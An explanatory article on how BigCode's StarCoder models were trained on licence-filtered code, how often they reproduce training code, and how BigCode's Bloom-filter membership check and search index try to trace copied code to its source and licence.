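# StarCoder's attribution tools and the reproduction of licensed code

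## What StarCoder was trained on and why licences matter

StarCoder is a family of large language models that write and complete computer code. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first two models, StarCoderBase and StarCoder, in May 2023. Each has 15.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues report in *StarCoder* (2023) that BigCode trained StarCoderBase on one trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) covering more than 80 programming languages, then trained it on a further 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. BigCode released StarCoder2 in 2024, in sizes of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Anyone can download the models, and unlike the developers of many rival models, BigCode also published the code it trained them on.

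That code comes from The Stack, a public dataset that BigCode built from repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub, choosing files by their licences. The choice matters to a developer who accepts a suggestion from the model, because the suggestion may be a copy of somebody's file, and the conditions of that file's licence still apply to a copy.

### Licences and memorisation

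Copyright covers source code by default, and a licence is the owner's permission to use it on stated terms. A permissive licence allows almost any reuse. The MIT licence, for example, lets a company put the code into a closed commercial product if it keeps the copyright notice and licence text. A copyleft licence sets stricter conditions. A company that distributes a program derived from code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), for instance, must release that program under the GPL too. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, call it unethical, and possibly illegal, to build closed software on copyleft code.

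BigCode left copyleft code out of its dataset, The Stack. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues explain in *The Stack* (2022) that copyleft advocates had objected strongly to models and outputs that might violate the licences' terms. Excluding this code removes the duty to share under the same licence, but not the duty to keep notices. MIT and Apache 2.0 both require notices to be kept, and BigCode detected these two licences most often, in 9.6% and 2.7% of the repositories it collected.

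BigCode's account of which licences it kept is inconsistent. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) states that the project kept only licences without an attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that users of the model would credit the source. That cannot be right, because the dataset contains a lot of MIT and Apache code, and those licences require attribution. The terms of use described in the same document also oblige anyone who downloads The Stack to honour attribution clauses where a licence has them. Someone who copies a file from the dataset can comply, because The Stack records where each file came from, but someone who gets the same lines from the model may receive no notice with them.

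Models can produce such copies because they memorise some of their training text. A language model learns by predicting the next token across that text. Most of what it learns is general, such as how programmers usually write a loop or open a file. But it learns some passages closely enough to reproduce them word for word, and it keeps no record of which file they came from. Al-Kaswan and Izadi describe two cases from GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. In one, Copilot produced copyrighted code without the required attribution or licence terms. In the other, it attached the wrong author and licence, which is arguably worse because a careful developer would then have complied with the wrong terms. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in 2022, and researchers have since measured how often StarCoder models reproduce their training data.

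### Filtering by licence

Between November 2021 and June 2022, BigCode's founders downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories. The owners of 26.4 million had declared a licence through GitHub's website. For the rest, the team ran a detector, a program that looks for licence-like files and lists the most likely licences for each, with confidence scores. The detector found no licence in more than 80% of repositories. A repository counted as permissive only if the most likely licence for every such file was permissive. This filter reduced the code in 30 popular languages from 29 terabytes to 3.1.

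BigCode's list of permissive licences at first wrongly included the MPL, LGPL and EPL. These are weak copyleft licences, which require changes to the licensed code, but not the whole program around it, to stay under the same terms. The team removed the files under these licences, less than 0.5% of the Python data, after someone pointed out the mistake. Kocetkov and colleagues also warn that the licence detector may have misclassified a number of repositories, and Li and colleagues repeat the warning for StarCoder.

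Copying between projects is the harder problem. The same file often appears in many repositories under different licences, and BigCode kept a file if at least one of those repositories was permissive. This rule keeps MIT files that GPL projects have legitimately borrowed, but it also keeps GPL files that somebody has pasted into an MIT project. Even a perfect licence detector would not prevent this mistake, because it can identify the licence in a repository but cannot establish whether the person who put it there had the right to grant it.

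Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets*, tried to measure how much copyleft code ends up in training datasets. They identified 53 language models trained on whole code files, traced their training data, and obtained six openly available datasets. For comparison, they collected 35 million files from GitHub repositories under the GPL or the AGPL, a related copyleft licence. They took up to 10,000 repositories for each of 32 languages. They then computed a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only when two files are identical, for every file and counted the matches. Separately, they searched the comment at the top of each file for the names of these licences.

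Across the six datasets they examined 514 million files and found 38 million exact copies of files in their copyleft collection.

| Dataset | Presented as permissive only | Files | Exact copies of files in copyleft repositories | Files whose opening comment names a copyleft licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 262.7 million | 16.1 million (6.14%) | 2.07 million (0.78%) |
| RedPajama | Yes | 28.8 million | 1.58 million (5.49%) | 15,544 (0.05%) |
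| The Pile | No | 18.0 million | 4.11 million (22.80%) | 0.82 million (4.56%) |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 million | 2.68 million (14.34%) | 2.84 million (15.21%) |
| GitHub-Code | No | 115.1 million | 5.54 million (4.81%) | 7.55 million (6.56%) |
| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 million | 7.99 million (11.24%) | 2.82 million (3.97%) |

The 6.14% figure for The Stack counts files that are also in a copyleft repository, but a match does not show which project had the file first. As Katzy and colleagues acknowledge, an MIT file that a GPL project lawfully borrowed counts the same as a GPL file that somebody relabelled. GitHub-Code has a lower overlap than The Stack even though it openly includes copyleft code. As a count of shared files, the figure is a minimum, because changing the indentation or deleting the licence header hides a copy from the hash, and the comparison set held only a sample of the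 copyleft code on GitHub.

The opening comments are better evidence. In about two million files in The Stack v1, these comments named the GPL or AGPL, although the dataset presented the files as permissively licensed. Their share, 0.78%, is well below the 4% to 15% in the unfiltered datasets, so the filter removed much of this code. Katzy and colleagues also found 5.1 million opening comments in The Stack with other language about ownership or copying. That count is weaker evidence, because one of their search phrases, "following conditions are met", is standard wording in the permissive BSD licence.

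### Removing near-duplicates

BigCode also removed duplicate files. It first dropped exact copies by comparing hashes, then looked for near-copies using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct fragments two files share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. Two files that share 850 of 1,000 distinct fragments score 0.85. Comparing every pair of files would take far too long, so BigCode used MinHash, which condenses each file into a short signature that a program can use to estimate similarity, and grouped files with matching signatures. At a threshold of 0.85, this removed 38.6% of the files in the first permissive dataset and more than half its volume. For StarCoder, the team lowered the threshold to 0.7 to catch less similar copies as well.

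The main reason for removing near-duplicates was to improve performance. In tests by Kocetkov and colleagues, a small model trained on permissive Python code solved 27.2% of a set of programming problems within 100 attempts each, and 37.0% when near-duplicates were removed from the training data. Removing them plausibly also reduces copying, since models tend to memorise code that is repeated in their training data. Katzy and colleagues cite experiments on another code model, CodeParrot, in which such repetition made a memorised snippet more likely to appear in the output.

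The method compares whole files, however, so a twenty-line function that programmers have pasted into thousands of otherwise different files will remain in most of them. Li and colleagues also ran out of time to deduplicate the Git commits, records of individual changes to code, which made up about 4% of StarCoder's training mix. Deduplication also keeps one file from each group of duplicates. For StarCoder2, BigCode preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which indicate popularity on GitHub, and used the latest commit date to break ties. This is a sensible way to pick good code, but it can keep a popular project's borrowed copy and remove the original from a lesser-known project.

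### Looking up code and opting out

In November 2022 BigCode released "Am I in The Stack", a web page where developers can check whether the dataset includes their GitHub repositories. Those who object can ask BigCode to remove their code from the next version. Forty-four people had done so by the time the team processed the data for StarCoder. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations, taking 22,066 files out of the source code.

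The opt-out procedure follows GitHub accounts. An open-source licence allows others to copy a project into their own repositories, and those copies stay in the dataset when the original author opts out. The lookup also misses these copies because it works on repository names, though BigCode later added tools that search the text of the files. Removal affects only future versions of the dataset, and Hughes and colleagues concede that taking specific information out of a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

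BigCode asked the people who opted out for their reasons. Some thought the project should have asked permission first, and some thought it unfair to use their work without paying for it. Others believed their code was too poor to train on, or knew it contained personal information. One group feared being named as the source of a model's output, because people might then hold them legally liable.

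The 50 people who took part in the project's interviews and workshops in early 2023, mostly in North America and Europe, had quite different views from the people who requested removal. Most felt neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed code. All of them liked the lookup tool, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. They valued knowing about the use and having a choice. We can't infer much about developers in general from either group. People who fill in a removal form have already decided to object, while the workshop participants came from a research institute, its community and two open-data events. Most developers whose code is in The Stack were in neither group, and they may consent to its use or may never have heard of the dataset.

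### What changed with The Stack v2

For StarCoder2, BigCode built a new version of the dataset, The Stack v2, on the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects and preserves source code. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes The Stack v2 as the industry standard for training code models.

In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) made licence detection more fine-grained. They found no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of repositories. In these, they ran ScanCode, a licence scanner, on every file likely to contain or mention a licence, such as LICENSE or README, and applied the result to the files under the same path. A borrowed library in its own folder can therefore get its own label, but only if the borrower copied the licence file along with the code.

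The more important change is that The Stack v2 includes files for which the scanner found no licence, alongside permissive files. The Stack v1 left them out. Lozhkov and colleagues still excluded commercially licensed and copyleft code. They left out copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and because there was fairly little of it. Yet, as Jahanshahi and Mockus point out in *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), code without a licence is legally "all rights reserved". A developer who receives a copy of MIT code can comply by adding the notice, but with unlicensed code there is no licence to comply with, so the developer would need the owner's permission or a legal exception such as fair use.

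Jahanshahi and Mockus also checked the labels in The Stack v2 against World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. They looked up each file by its hash, found the project that first committed it, and compared that project and its licence with those listed in The Stack. Of 583 million files, 90.3 million appeared in more than one project. For 60.9 million of these, about two thirds, The Stack listed a project other than the earliest. In most such cases the two projects had the same kind of licence, or both had none, so the listed licence terms were roughly right, but a developer relying on the dataset might still credit the wrong people.

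In the other 22.5 million cases the licences differed. The largest group, 10.3 million files, had a permissive label in The Stack but came from projects with no licence. For these, a developer could find the listed repository, copy its notice faithfully, and still lack permission from whoever wrote the code. Another 9.3 million files had the opposite, harmless mismatch: The Stack listed no licence, but the original project had a permissive one. About 1.0 million files listed as permissive, and 1.9 million listed as having no licence, came from projects with restrictive licences. These numbers are approximate because Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed that each file carried its project's licence, which is not always true, and they could not trace code that was first written outside public repositories.

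## How much training code StarCoder models reproduce

A wrong licence label in The Stack harms a developer only if the model reproduces the mislabelled code. Researchers have measured the reproduction of training code since 2023, and their headline figures for StarCoder models range from under 1% to 75%. The figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things and picked their samples differently.

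### What counts as extractable

The strictest test uses a definition that Carlini and colleagues proposed for language models in general. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) applied it to StarCoder2. A string *s* is extractable from a model *f* with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* immediately followed by *s*, and *f* outputs exactly *s* when given *p* under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which removes the randomness that chat and coding products usually add.

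To test whether a model can reproduce a passage from its training data, a researcher takes 300 consecutive tokens from a Java file in that data and gives the model the first 250. The model then generates 50 more, always adding the most probable next token. If all 50 match the original, the passage is extractable. The test misses close copies, because even one renamed variable makes the passage fail. It can also count passages the model hasn't memorized, because some code is so predictable that a model could complete it without having seen the file.

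### Unprompted output from StarCoder

In an earlier experiment, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, 2023) started from the model's output instead of chosen passages. They gave StarCoder only a start-of-text marker and collected 20,000 outputs. They ranked these using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and compared a larger model's perplexity with a smaller one's. Both models predict a common licence header well, so a passage that only the larger model predicts well is more likely to be less common text that it memorised.

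StarCoder's training data was too big for the team's copy-detection software, so they searched GitHub by hand for the code in the 100 top-ranked outputs. They found an exact match of more than six lines for 75 of the outputs. About 65% of the memorised material was code logic, which they defined broadly enough to include import statements.

One output matched a file on GitHub, including its cryptocurrency addresses, but had a different email address. A match on GitHub does not prove that the file was in the training set, but the changed email address is good evidence that this one was. BigCode had replaced email addresses before training, so the model had probably learned the altered copy.

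Yang and colleagues could study the causes of memorisation more closely in CodeParrot, an older Python model with a smaller training set. In 20,000 outputs, the version with 1.5 billion parameters produced 40,125 different memorised snippets, and the version with 110 million produced 23,574. Snippets that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The team also prompted the larger model with function headers, which is closer to how programmers use these tools. Of 381 sampled snippets, 304 then contained code logic, compared with 239 without a prompt.

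### Java passages in StarCoder2

Salerno and colleagues tested StarCoder2 on 1,000 Java passages drawn at random from those with more than three duplicates in its training data. These duplicates remained after BigCode had removed near-duplicate files. They tested all three model sizes, then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test.

| Model | Original, 100-token prefix | Original, 250-token prefix | Fine-tuned, 100-token prefix | Fine-tuned, 250-token prefix |
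|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 48.3% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 39.5% | 49.8% | 11.6% | 17.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.5% | 54.9% | 15.5% | 23.5% |

Larger models and longer prefixes both raised the reproduction rate. Each prefix was 100 to 250 tokens copied exactly from the original file. This affects the risk to developers, because those editing a copy of an open-source project routinely supply that kind of context, while those writing a new program mostly do so only in boilerplate.

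The rate also depended heavily on the kind of text. Two of the researchers sorted the passages independently and kept the 899 on which they agreed. These are the results for the 15B model, whose totals fit the tests with 100-token prefixes:

| Kind of passage | Passages | Extracted from the original model | Extracted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other data tables | 164 | 133 (81%) | 47 (29%) |
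| Licence texts | 124 | 94 (76%) | 15 (12%) |
| Code logic | 388 | 136 (35%) | 62 (16%) |
| Documentation | 173 | 52 (30%) | 16 (9%) |
| Test code | 50 | 4 (8%) | 4 (8%) |

StarCoder2 reproduces licence texts far more reliably than the code they cover. This helps little with attribution, because a model can reproduce the MIT licence without any record of which project a function came from.

The files used for fine-tuning offer a rough check on how many of these completions come from memory of the particular file. They came from copyleft repositories, which BigCode had excluded, and the researchers who compiled them had removed near-duplicates of files in The Stack. Even so, before any fine-tuning, the 15B model, given 100 tokens, exactly completed 30.0% of the passages that occurred more than three times in this new set. Its rate was about 2% for passages that occurred only once. In a related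 sample, Salerno and colleagues found that 107 of 120 passages the 3B model could complete were licence texts, which many other files contain. Exact completion is therefore weak evidence of copying from a given file when the text is common, and much better evidence when it is rare.

Fine-tuning more than halved the extraction of the original training data, and nearly all of the drop came in the first of three passes through the new files. But the new files became extractable. With 100-token prefixes, the fine-tuned 15B model completed 7.5% of passages that occurred once in the fine-tuning data, 35.2% of those that occurred twice, 54.4% of those that occurred three times and 60.9% of those that occurred more than three times. StarCoder2's developers had tried to keep copyleft text out of the model, but a company that fine-tuned it on such files would have made that text easier to extract.

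In Salerno and colleagues' experiments, extraction of the most repeated fine-tuning passages rose by 36.8 percentage points in the 3B model and 30.9 in the 15B model. For passages that occurred one, two or three times, extraction rose more in the 15B model. The paper concludes that smaller models are more prone to memorising fine-tuning data, but its results support this only for the most repeated passages.

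### Functional memorisation

Two studies from 2026 tried other ways of telling memorisation from general skill. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) changed a prompt in small steps and recorded the largest fall in performance between consecutive steps. A model that has memorised an answer should fail abruptly once the prompt no longer matches. The 15B StarCoder2 model was among the most sensitive of the eight they tested, scoring up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training data. However, they acknowledge that a model may also score high because it never learned to solve the altered problem, so the score alone cannot establish copying.

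In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used a counterfactual test that compared a target model, trained on certain code, with a reference model that was as similar as possible but had not been trained on that code. If only the target reproduces a function, the extra training is the likely reason. StarCoder and StarCoderBase suit this test because only StarCoder was trained further on Python.

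The team looked for functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a training function does but writes the code differently. They sampled functions of 10 to 50 lines from the Python data and used a language model to pick out those with distinctive logic, such as a company's business rules, until they had 5,000. Each tested model received a function's signature (its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, and wrote the body by greedy decoding.

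To compare behaviour, an AI coding agent built an environment in which the original function could run and devised ten sets of inputs. It ran the original and both models' versions on each set, and compared return values, errors, printed output, changes to files and other effects. The functional similarity of two versions is the share of inputs on which all of these match:

similarity = (inputs with identical results) ÷ (all inputs tested)

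A function counted as functionally memorised if the target model's version scored at least 0.8 and the reference model's version scored less. The target's text also had to differ from the original, scoring below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The agent reached a usable result for about 90% of functions, after at least eight valid inputs that together covered 80% of the original's lines.

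One function in the training data contained hard-coded values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B, an open model from another developer, wrote a completely restructured version that gave the same results as the original on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. The OLMo version's BLEU score was only 0.26, so a text comparison would have classified it as new code.

Meeus and colleagues found that StarCoder and CrystalCoder, a 7B model trained partly on the same code, had functionally memorised 0.3–0.5% of functions. The rate for OLMo-3-32B was 1.0–3.4%, depending on the dataset and programming language. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the OLMo functions that the execution test flagged. Of the functions that text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the overlap was in boilerplate or comments.

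The StarCoder figure has biases in both directions. The team says the Python code was already in StarCoderBase's training corpus. The count covers only what the additional training contributed, so it leaves out any function that StarCoderBase had already memorised. The additional training also made StarCoder better at Python in general, so some of the matches may reflect skill rather than memorisation. StarCoder is also weaker than OLMo-3-32B and wrote fewer working functions of any kind, which would lower its rate regardless of how much it had memorised.

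Functional memorisation matters less for licensing than near-verbatim memorisation, because copyright protects how code is written, not what it does. It is a greater concern for a company that wants to keep an algorithm secret.

### Why 75%, 54.9% and under 1% do not conflict

The 75% found by Yang and colleagues is a share of 100 outputs, which they selected from 20,000 because the outputs looked memorised. Those 75 outputs are about 0.4% of all 20,000. The true rate could be much higher, since nobody searched for the other 19,900.

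The 54.9% from Salerno and colleagues is a share of training passages, not of outputs. They chose passages with several duplicates, which models are more likely to memorise, and gave the model the exact text that preceded each one. Meeus and colleagues favoured functions with unusual logic and did not select for duplication. They then excluded everything the reference model could also write and everything close to a textual copy. Because of these differences, their rate would be far below 54.9% even for the same model.

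None of these figures measures the chance that a suggestion accepted in ordinary work is a copy. That would require checking a large sample of real prompts and suggestions against the full training data.

### Whether models name the right licence

A developer who suspects a copy could ask the model for the licence. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. They first needed a standard for striking similarity, the legal term for output so similar to existing code that independent creation is implausible. To set it, they had WizardCoder-15B, a fine-tuned version of StarCoder, complete 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 with no similar function in that data.

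Similar wording alone was not enough to show copying, because the model sometimes reproduced simple functions it had never seen. The team settled on four conditions: the original function has more than ten lines, its cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through the code) is above 3, the output's text similarity to it is above 0.6, and the two share at least one identical comment. Twenty-four functions from the training data met all four conditions, and no unseen functions did. In a second round, five developers and three lawyers reviewed 33 further matches without knowing where the code came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

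Xu and colleagues then gave 14 models the openings of 4,187 widely reused functions with a licence notice at the top of the file. Whenever a model's output was strikingly similar to the original, they asked it for the licence. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, produced 13 such outputs (0.31%) and named the right licence for three. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, produced 47 (1.12%) and named the right licence for about 74% of them. The 14 models did worst on copyleft code, naming the right licence for two of the 25 outputs that closely matched copyleft functions. Both correct answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

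None of StarCoder2's 13 strikingly similar outputs matched copyleft code, and Xu and colleagues suggest that BigCode's more detailed licence detection may be the reason. But copyleft code accounted for only about 6% of the strikingly similar outputs from all the models, so a model with 13 could easily have none by chance. To be more certain of copying, the standard ignores short functions and any copy without a matching comment. This makes 0.31% a low estimate for these functions, which are more widely copied than most code.

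*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) examines licensed code that GPT-4 generates and whether the model shows any awareness of restrictive licences. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool for finding the likely origin and licence of generated code.

### Reducing memorisation through training

Repetition drives memorisation, so removing duplicates is the obvious remedy, but different kinds of duplicate are associated with different kinds of reproduction. Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates of each function in the data used for OLMo-3-32B's later training. Python functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had 4.8 textual near-duplicates on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour averaged just 0.9 textual duplicates but 83 semantic ones, compared with 14 semantic duplicates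 for functions it did not reproduce. Semantic duplicates are differently written functions that an embedding model, which represents code as a list of numbers, placed very close together. The pattern held in all five programming languages tested.

MinHash, the method BigCode used, finds textual duplicates and would miss most semantic ones. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend semantic deduplication as well, though they did not test whether training a model on data cleaned this way reduces memorisation. Removing semantic duplicates may also hinder learning, because training on the same logic in many forms helps a model learn general ideas.

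Another option is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, used it when fine-tuning CodeLlama, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder models. The models memorised substantially less and kept their ability to write working code, though they predicted text slightly less well. The experiment covered only fine-tuning on 25 repositories, so it doesn't show whether the method would be practical for training a model like StarCoder from scratch.

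Developers can also try to suppress copies after training. Meeus and colleagues compared two kinds of preference training on 275 Python functions that OLMo-3-32B had memorised. Negative preference optimisation only lowers the probability of the memorised version, while direct preference optimisation also raises the probability of an alternative. The best alternatives were versions that another AI model had rewritten to look and behave differently.

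They measured the loss of utility with a score that averaged two coding benchmarks and the model's agreement with its earlier output on unrelated prompts. The original model scored 1 by definition. Negative preference optimisation could bring memorisation down to the reference model's level, but utility fell to about 0.75. Direct preference optimisation with rewritten functions reduced memorisation while keeping utility above 0.9. Some of the apparent success may be superficial, since changing one branch of a function can make it fail the execution test while most of the copied logic remains. Both methods need a list of memorised functions to train against, so they cannot target copies that nobody has found.

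## How BigCode's attribution tools work and what they miss

Models are unreliable at naming the licence of the code they copy, so BigCode built tools that search the training data instead. The first came with SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that BigCode released in December 2022, before StarCoder. On SantaCoder's download page, BigCode warned that the model could reproduce training code verbatim and that the code's licence might require attribution. The page linked to a search index where users could look for the source. Hughes and colleagues describe a fast membership check alongside this full-text search, and StarCoder's tools use the same two steps.

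Suppose StarCoder generates a 300-character Python function that retries a failed download, and a developer using Hugging Face's llm-vscode extension for the VS Code editor wants to know whether the function is a copy. Pressing Cmd+Shift+A sends the code to the membership check, according to the extension's documentation as reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

### The membership check

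*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes that AI developers publish a compact record of their training data, so that anyone can check whether a text is in it. The record for StarCoder is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a 50-character string, a program runs it through several hash functions. Each function turns the string into a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up a string, the program computes its positions again and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the string is not in the record.

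Bits never go back to 0, so looking up a stored string always succeeds. False positives are possible, because other strings may happen to have set all the bits that a new string needs. For a filter with *m* bits, *n* stored strings and *k* hash functions, the chance of a false positive is approximately:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Marone and Van Durme use about 14 bits per string. Assuming ten hash functions, which is close to the best number for that size, the false positive rate p is (1 − e^(−10/14))^10, or about 0.0012, near their target of 1 in 1,000.

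Even that rate adds up over a whole snippet, because the program looks up each of the 251 overlapping 50-character strings in the 300-character function. If the errors are independent, a completely original function has about a 22% chance of at least one false match. The chance of two false matches exactly 50 characters apart is only about 1 in 5,000, so a run of matches is much better evidence than a single one.

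Marone and Van Durme cut each file into non-overlapping 50-character tiles (characters 1 to 50, 51 to 100 and so on) and store only those in the filter. About 800 GB of code yields 16 billion tiles, which at 14 bits each take up roughly 28 GB. Li and colleagues give the actual size as 26 GB, about 3% of the data. Storing every overlapping 50-character string would take about fifty times as much space, more than the code itself.

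The check can miss short copies because it finds a match only if the copied passage contains a complete 50-character tile. A passage must be at least 99 characters long (2 × 50 − 1) to be sure of containing one. A 50-character copy has a 1-in-50 chance of containing one, and a 75-character copy has a 26-in-50 chance. Different indentation does not prevent a match, because the program normalises whitespace first.

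### The search index

If the check highlights most of the retry function, the developer has to paste the code into a separate web page, StarCoder Search, to find the source, because the filter holds no file names. A full search index like the one behind that page needs far more storage than the filter. Marone and Van Durme give the example of ROOTS, a 1.54-terabyte text collection with a 2.78-terabyte search index.

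Li and colleagues built StarCoder's index with the search software Elasticsearch. It converts the code to lower case, replaces accented letters with plain ones, and splits the text into overlapping three-character pieces, so that "retry" becomes "ret", "etr" and "try". It then ranks files with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document *D* matches a query *Q*:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| ÷ L)]

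The sum runs over the pieces *q* in the query. f(q, D) is the number of times a piece occurs in the file, |D| is the file's length and L is the average file length. IDF(q) is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of files and n is the number that contain the piece, so rare pieces count for more. The constant k₁, normally 1.2, makes each repetition of a piece add less than the one before. The constant b, normally 0.75, lowers the scores of long files. A developer tracing a copy may therefore find that a file containing the exact function among 2,000 other lines ranks below a short file that merely resembles the function.

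The search leads to the matching file and its repository, and developers can filter results by username or licence. If the top result is an MIT-licensed file with the same retry function, the developer knows which notice to look for. But BM25 ranks any file that shares pieces with the query, regardless of their order, so the developer still has to compare the two texts. They must also judge whether the shared code is distinctive enough to be a copy, and whether the repository's owner wrote it.

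### Hard cases

Boilerplate such as standard licence headers easily triggers the membership check, because these headers are much longer than 99 characters and appear in a huge number of files. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither tool is designed to distinguish generic code from protected code. Marone and Van Durme demonstrated a similar filter, built on the Pile dataset, with the fast inverse square root, a famous routine from the game *Quake III*. The filter matched the routine, but also some of the surrounding preprocessor directives, which are instructions to the compiler.

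Renaming a variable can cause the membership check to miss copied code. If the original function uses the name "attempt" every 40 characters and StarCoder writes "tries" instead, the two versions share no 50-character string, and the developer sees no match. The search index is less affected, because each change of "attempt" alters only the nine three-character pieces that overlap it. But a developer who has just seen no match has little reason to open the index.

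A copied function shorter than 50 characters can match in the filter only if the surrounding code is also copied, and one of 50 to 98 characters matches only by chance. The developer can still search for it in the index, but a short query has few distinctive pieces, so many files may score highly. Neither tool is designed to find functional memorisation, because both compare text rather than behaviour.

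The tools can also find matching text but credit the wrong source when code has been copied between repositories. BigCode removed near-duplicate files before training, so the index may contain only a borrower's copy, in which case it returns the borrower's name and licence. Jahanshahi and Mockus found this kind of error to be common in The Stack v2.

The tools also cannot find code outside the training set. This is a minor limitation for the original StarCoder, which could not have memorised files it was not trained on, but a company that fine-tunes the model on other code would need to index that code too. The VS Code extension also works with other models, such as Meta's Code Llama, but its attribution command still checks The Stack. A clean result for Code Llama is therefore little evidence of whether the model copied from the rest of its training data. For StarCoder2, BigCode extended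 the membership check to documentation, textbooks and papers. The new filter takes up about 70 GB and, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* explains, finds only exact matches for long strings.

### Accuracy and availability

Li and colleagues do not report how often the tools catch copies in StarCoder's output, or how often they flag original code. The closest published test used ordinary prose. Marone and Van Durme mixed text from the Pile, which dates from 2020, with paragraphs from *New York Times* articles of August 2023. They classified a passage as part of the Pile if the longest run of matches covered more than 90% of it. This rule classified every passage correctly and took 0.015 seconds per passage, while an equally accurate full-text search took 11.28 seconds.

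The measured false-positive rate for individual strings was 7 in 10,000, slightly better than planned. But this was an easy test, because every passage was either an exact copy or entirely new. Code with a few edits would be harder. The new articles also contained some genuine matches, including the name of a US government agency, so even a correct match can be a coincidence.

A developer in late 2026 probably can't rely on the second step. In Hugging Face's *Not working* thread, users of StarCoder Search reported repeated failures, and a maintainer eventually said that the team had to move to another server and re-index the whole collection. BigCode still listed the StarCoder and StarCoder2 search pages in December 2025, but that doesn't mean the searches worked. BigCode's *santacoder-search* page displayed a runtime error more than two years after its last update. A user on Hugging Face's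 forum described the VS Code extension as deprecated, and the last code update in the Ecosyste.ms record dates from July 2024.

### GitHub Copilot's filter and code referencing

To find matches for Copilot's suggestions, GitHub searches public code instead of Copilot's training data. GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot would check each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public code on GitHub. Users can block matching suggestions, or allow them and see where the code appears.

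According to GitHub's documentation, the log entry for an accepted inline suggestion includes the location of the inserted code, a link to each matching file and its licence, or "NOASSERTION" if GitHub found no licence. In Copilot Chat, GitHub also displays the matching snippet. Seeing several repositories together helps a developer notice conflicting licences, but the list does not show who wrote the code first.

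Copilot's check has many of the same weaknesses as BigCode's. GitHub says the check skips suggestions that the user has altered, and its index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub recommends testing the feature by generating fizz buzz, a beginner's exercise with many near-identical solutions, so generic code evidently counts as a match. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure includes generic code and leaves out any copies that the search misses, so it doesn't measure how much Copilot copies.

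### Membership inference

When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can only infer from a model's behaviour whether the data included a particular file. TraWiC, a method Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh introduced in 2024, hides parts of a file, such as variable names, strings and comments, and asks the model to fill them in. A classifier uses the number of correct guesses to estimate whether the model was trained on the file. Unusual names and comments are the most informative, since a model can guess a loop counter called "i" without having seen the file.

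This is useful to a programmer who suspects that a company trained on their code, because they already have the file to test. A developer with a generated snippet doesn't know which file to test. Even a correct answer about one file wouldn't show whether the snippet came from that file or from another project with the same code.

### OLMoTrace and SourceTracker

Newer tracing systems search the training data itself and are designed to stay fast as that data grows. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025 for the openly trained OLMo models, finds the longest word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, then ranks the documents that contain them with BM25. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMoTrace can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. But it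 depends on exact matches, so renamed variables break up the passages it looks for.

Gurioli and colleagues designed HybridSourceTracker (HST) to handle renaming. Its first stage uses SourceTracker, a model with 300 million parameters that converts a piece of code into a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on 60-token fragments, half of which had renamed identifiers, so that each fragment's numbers would be close to those of the complete snippet it came from. A vector database then finds the 100 closest snippets without comparing the query with every stored snippet.

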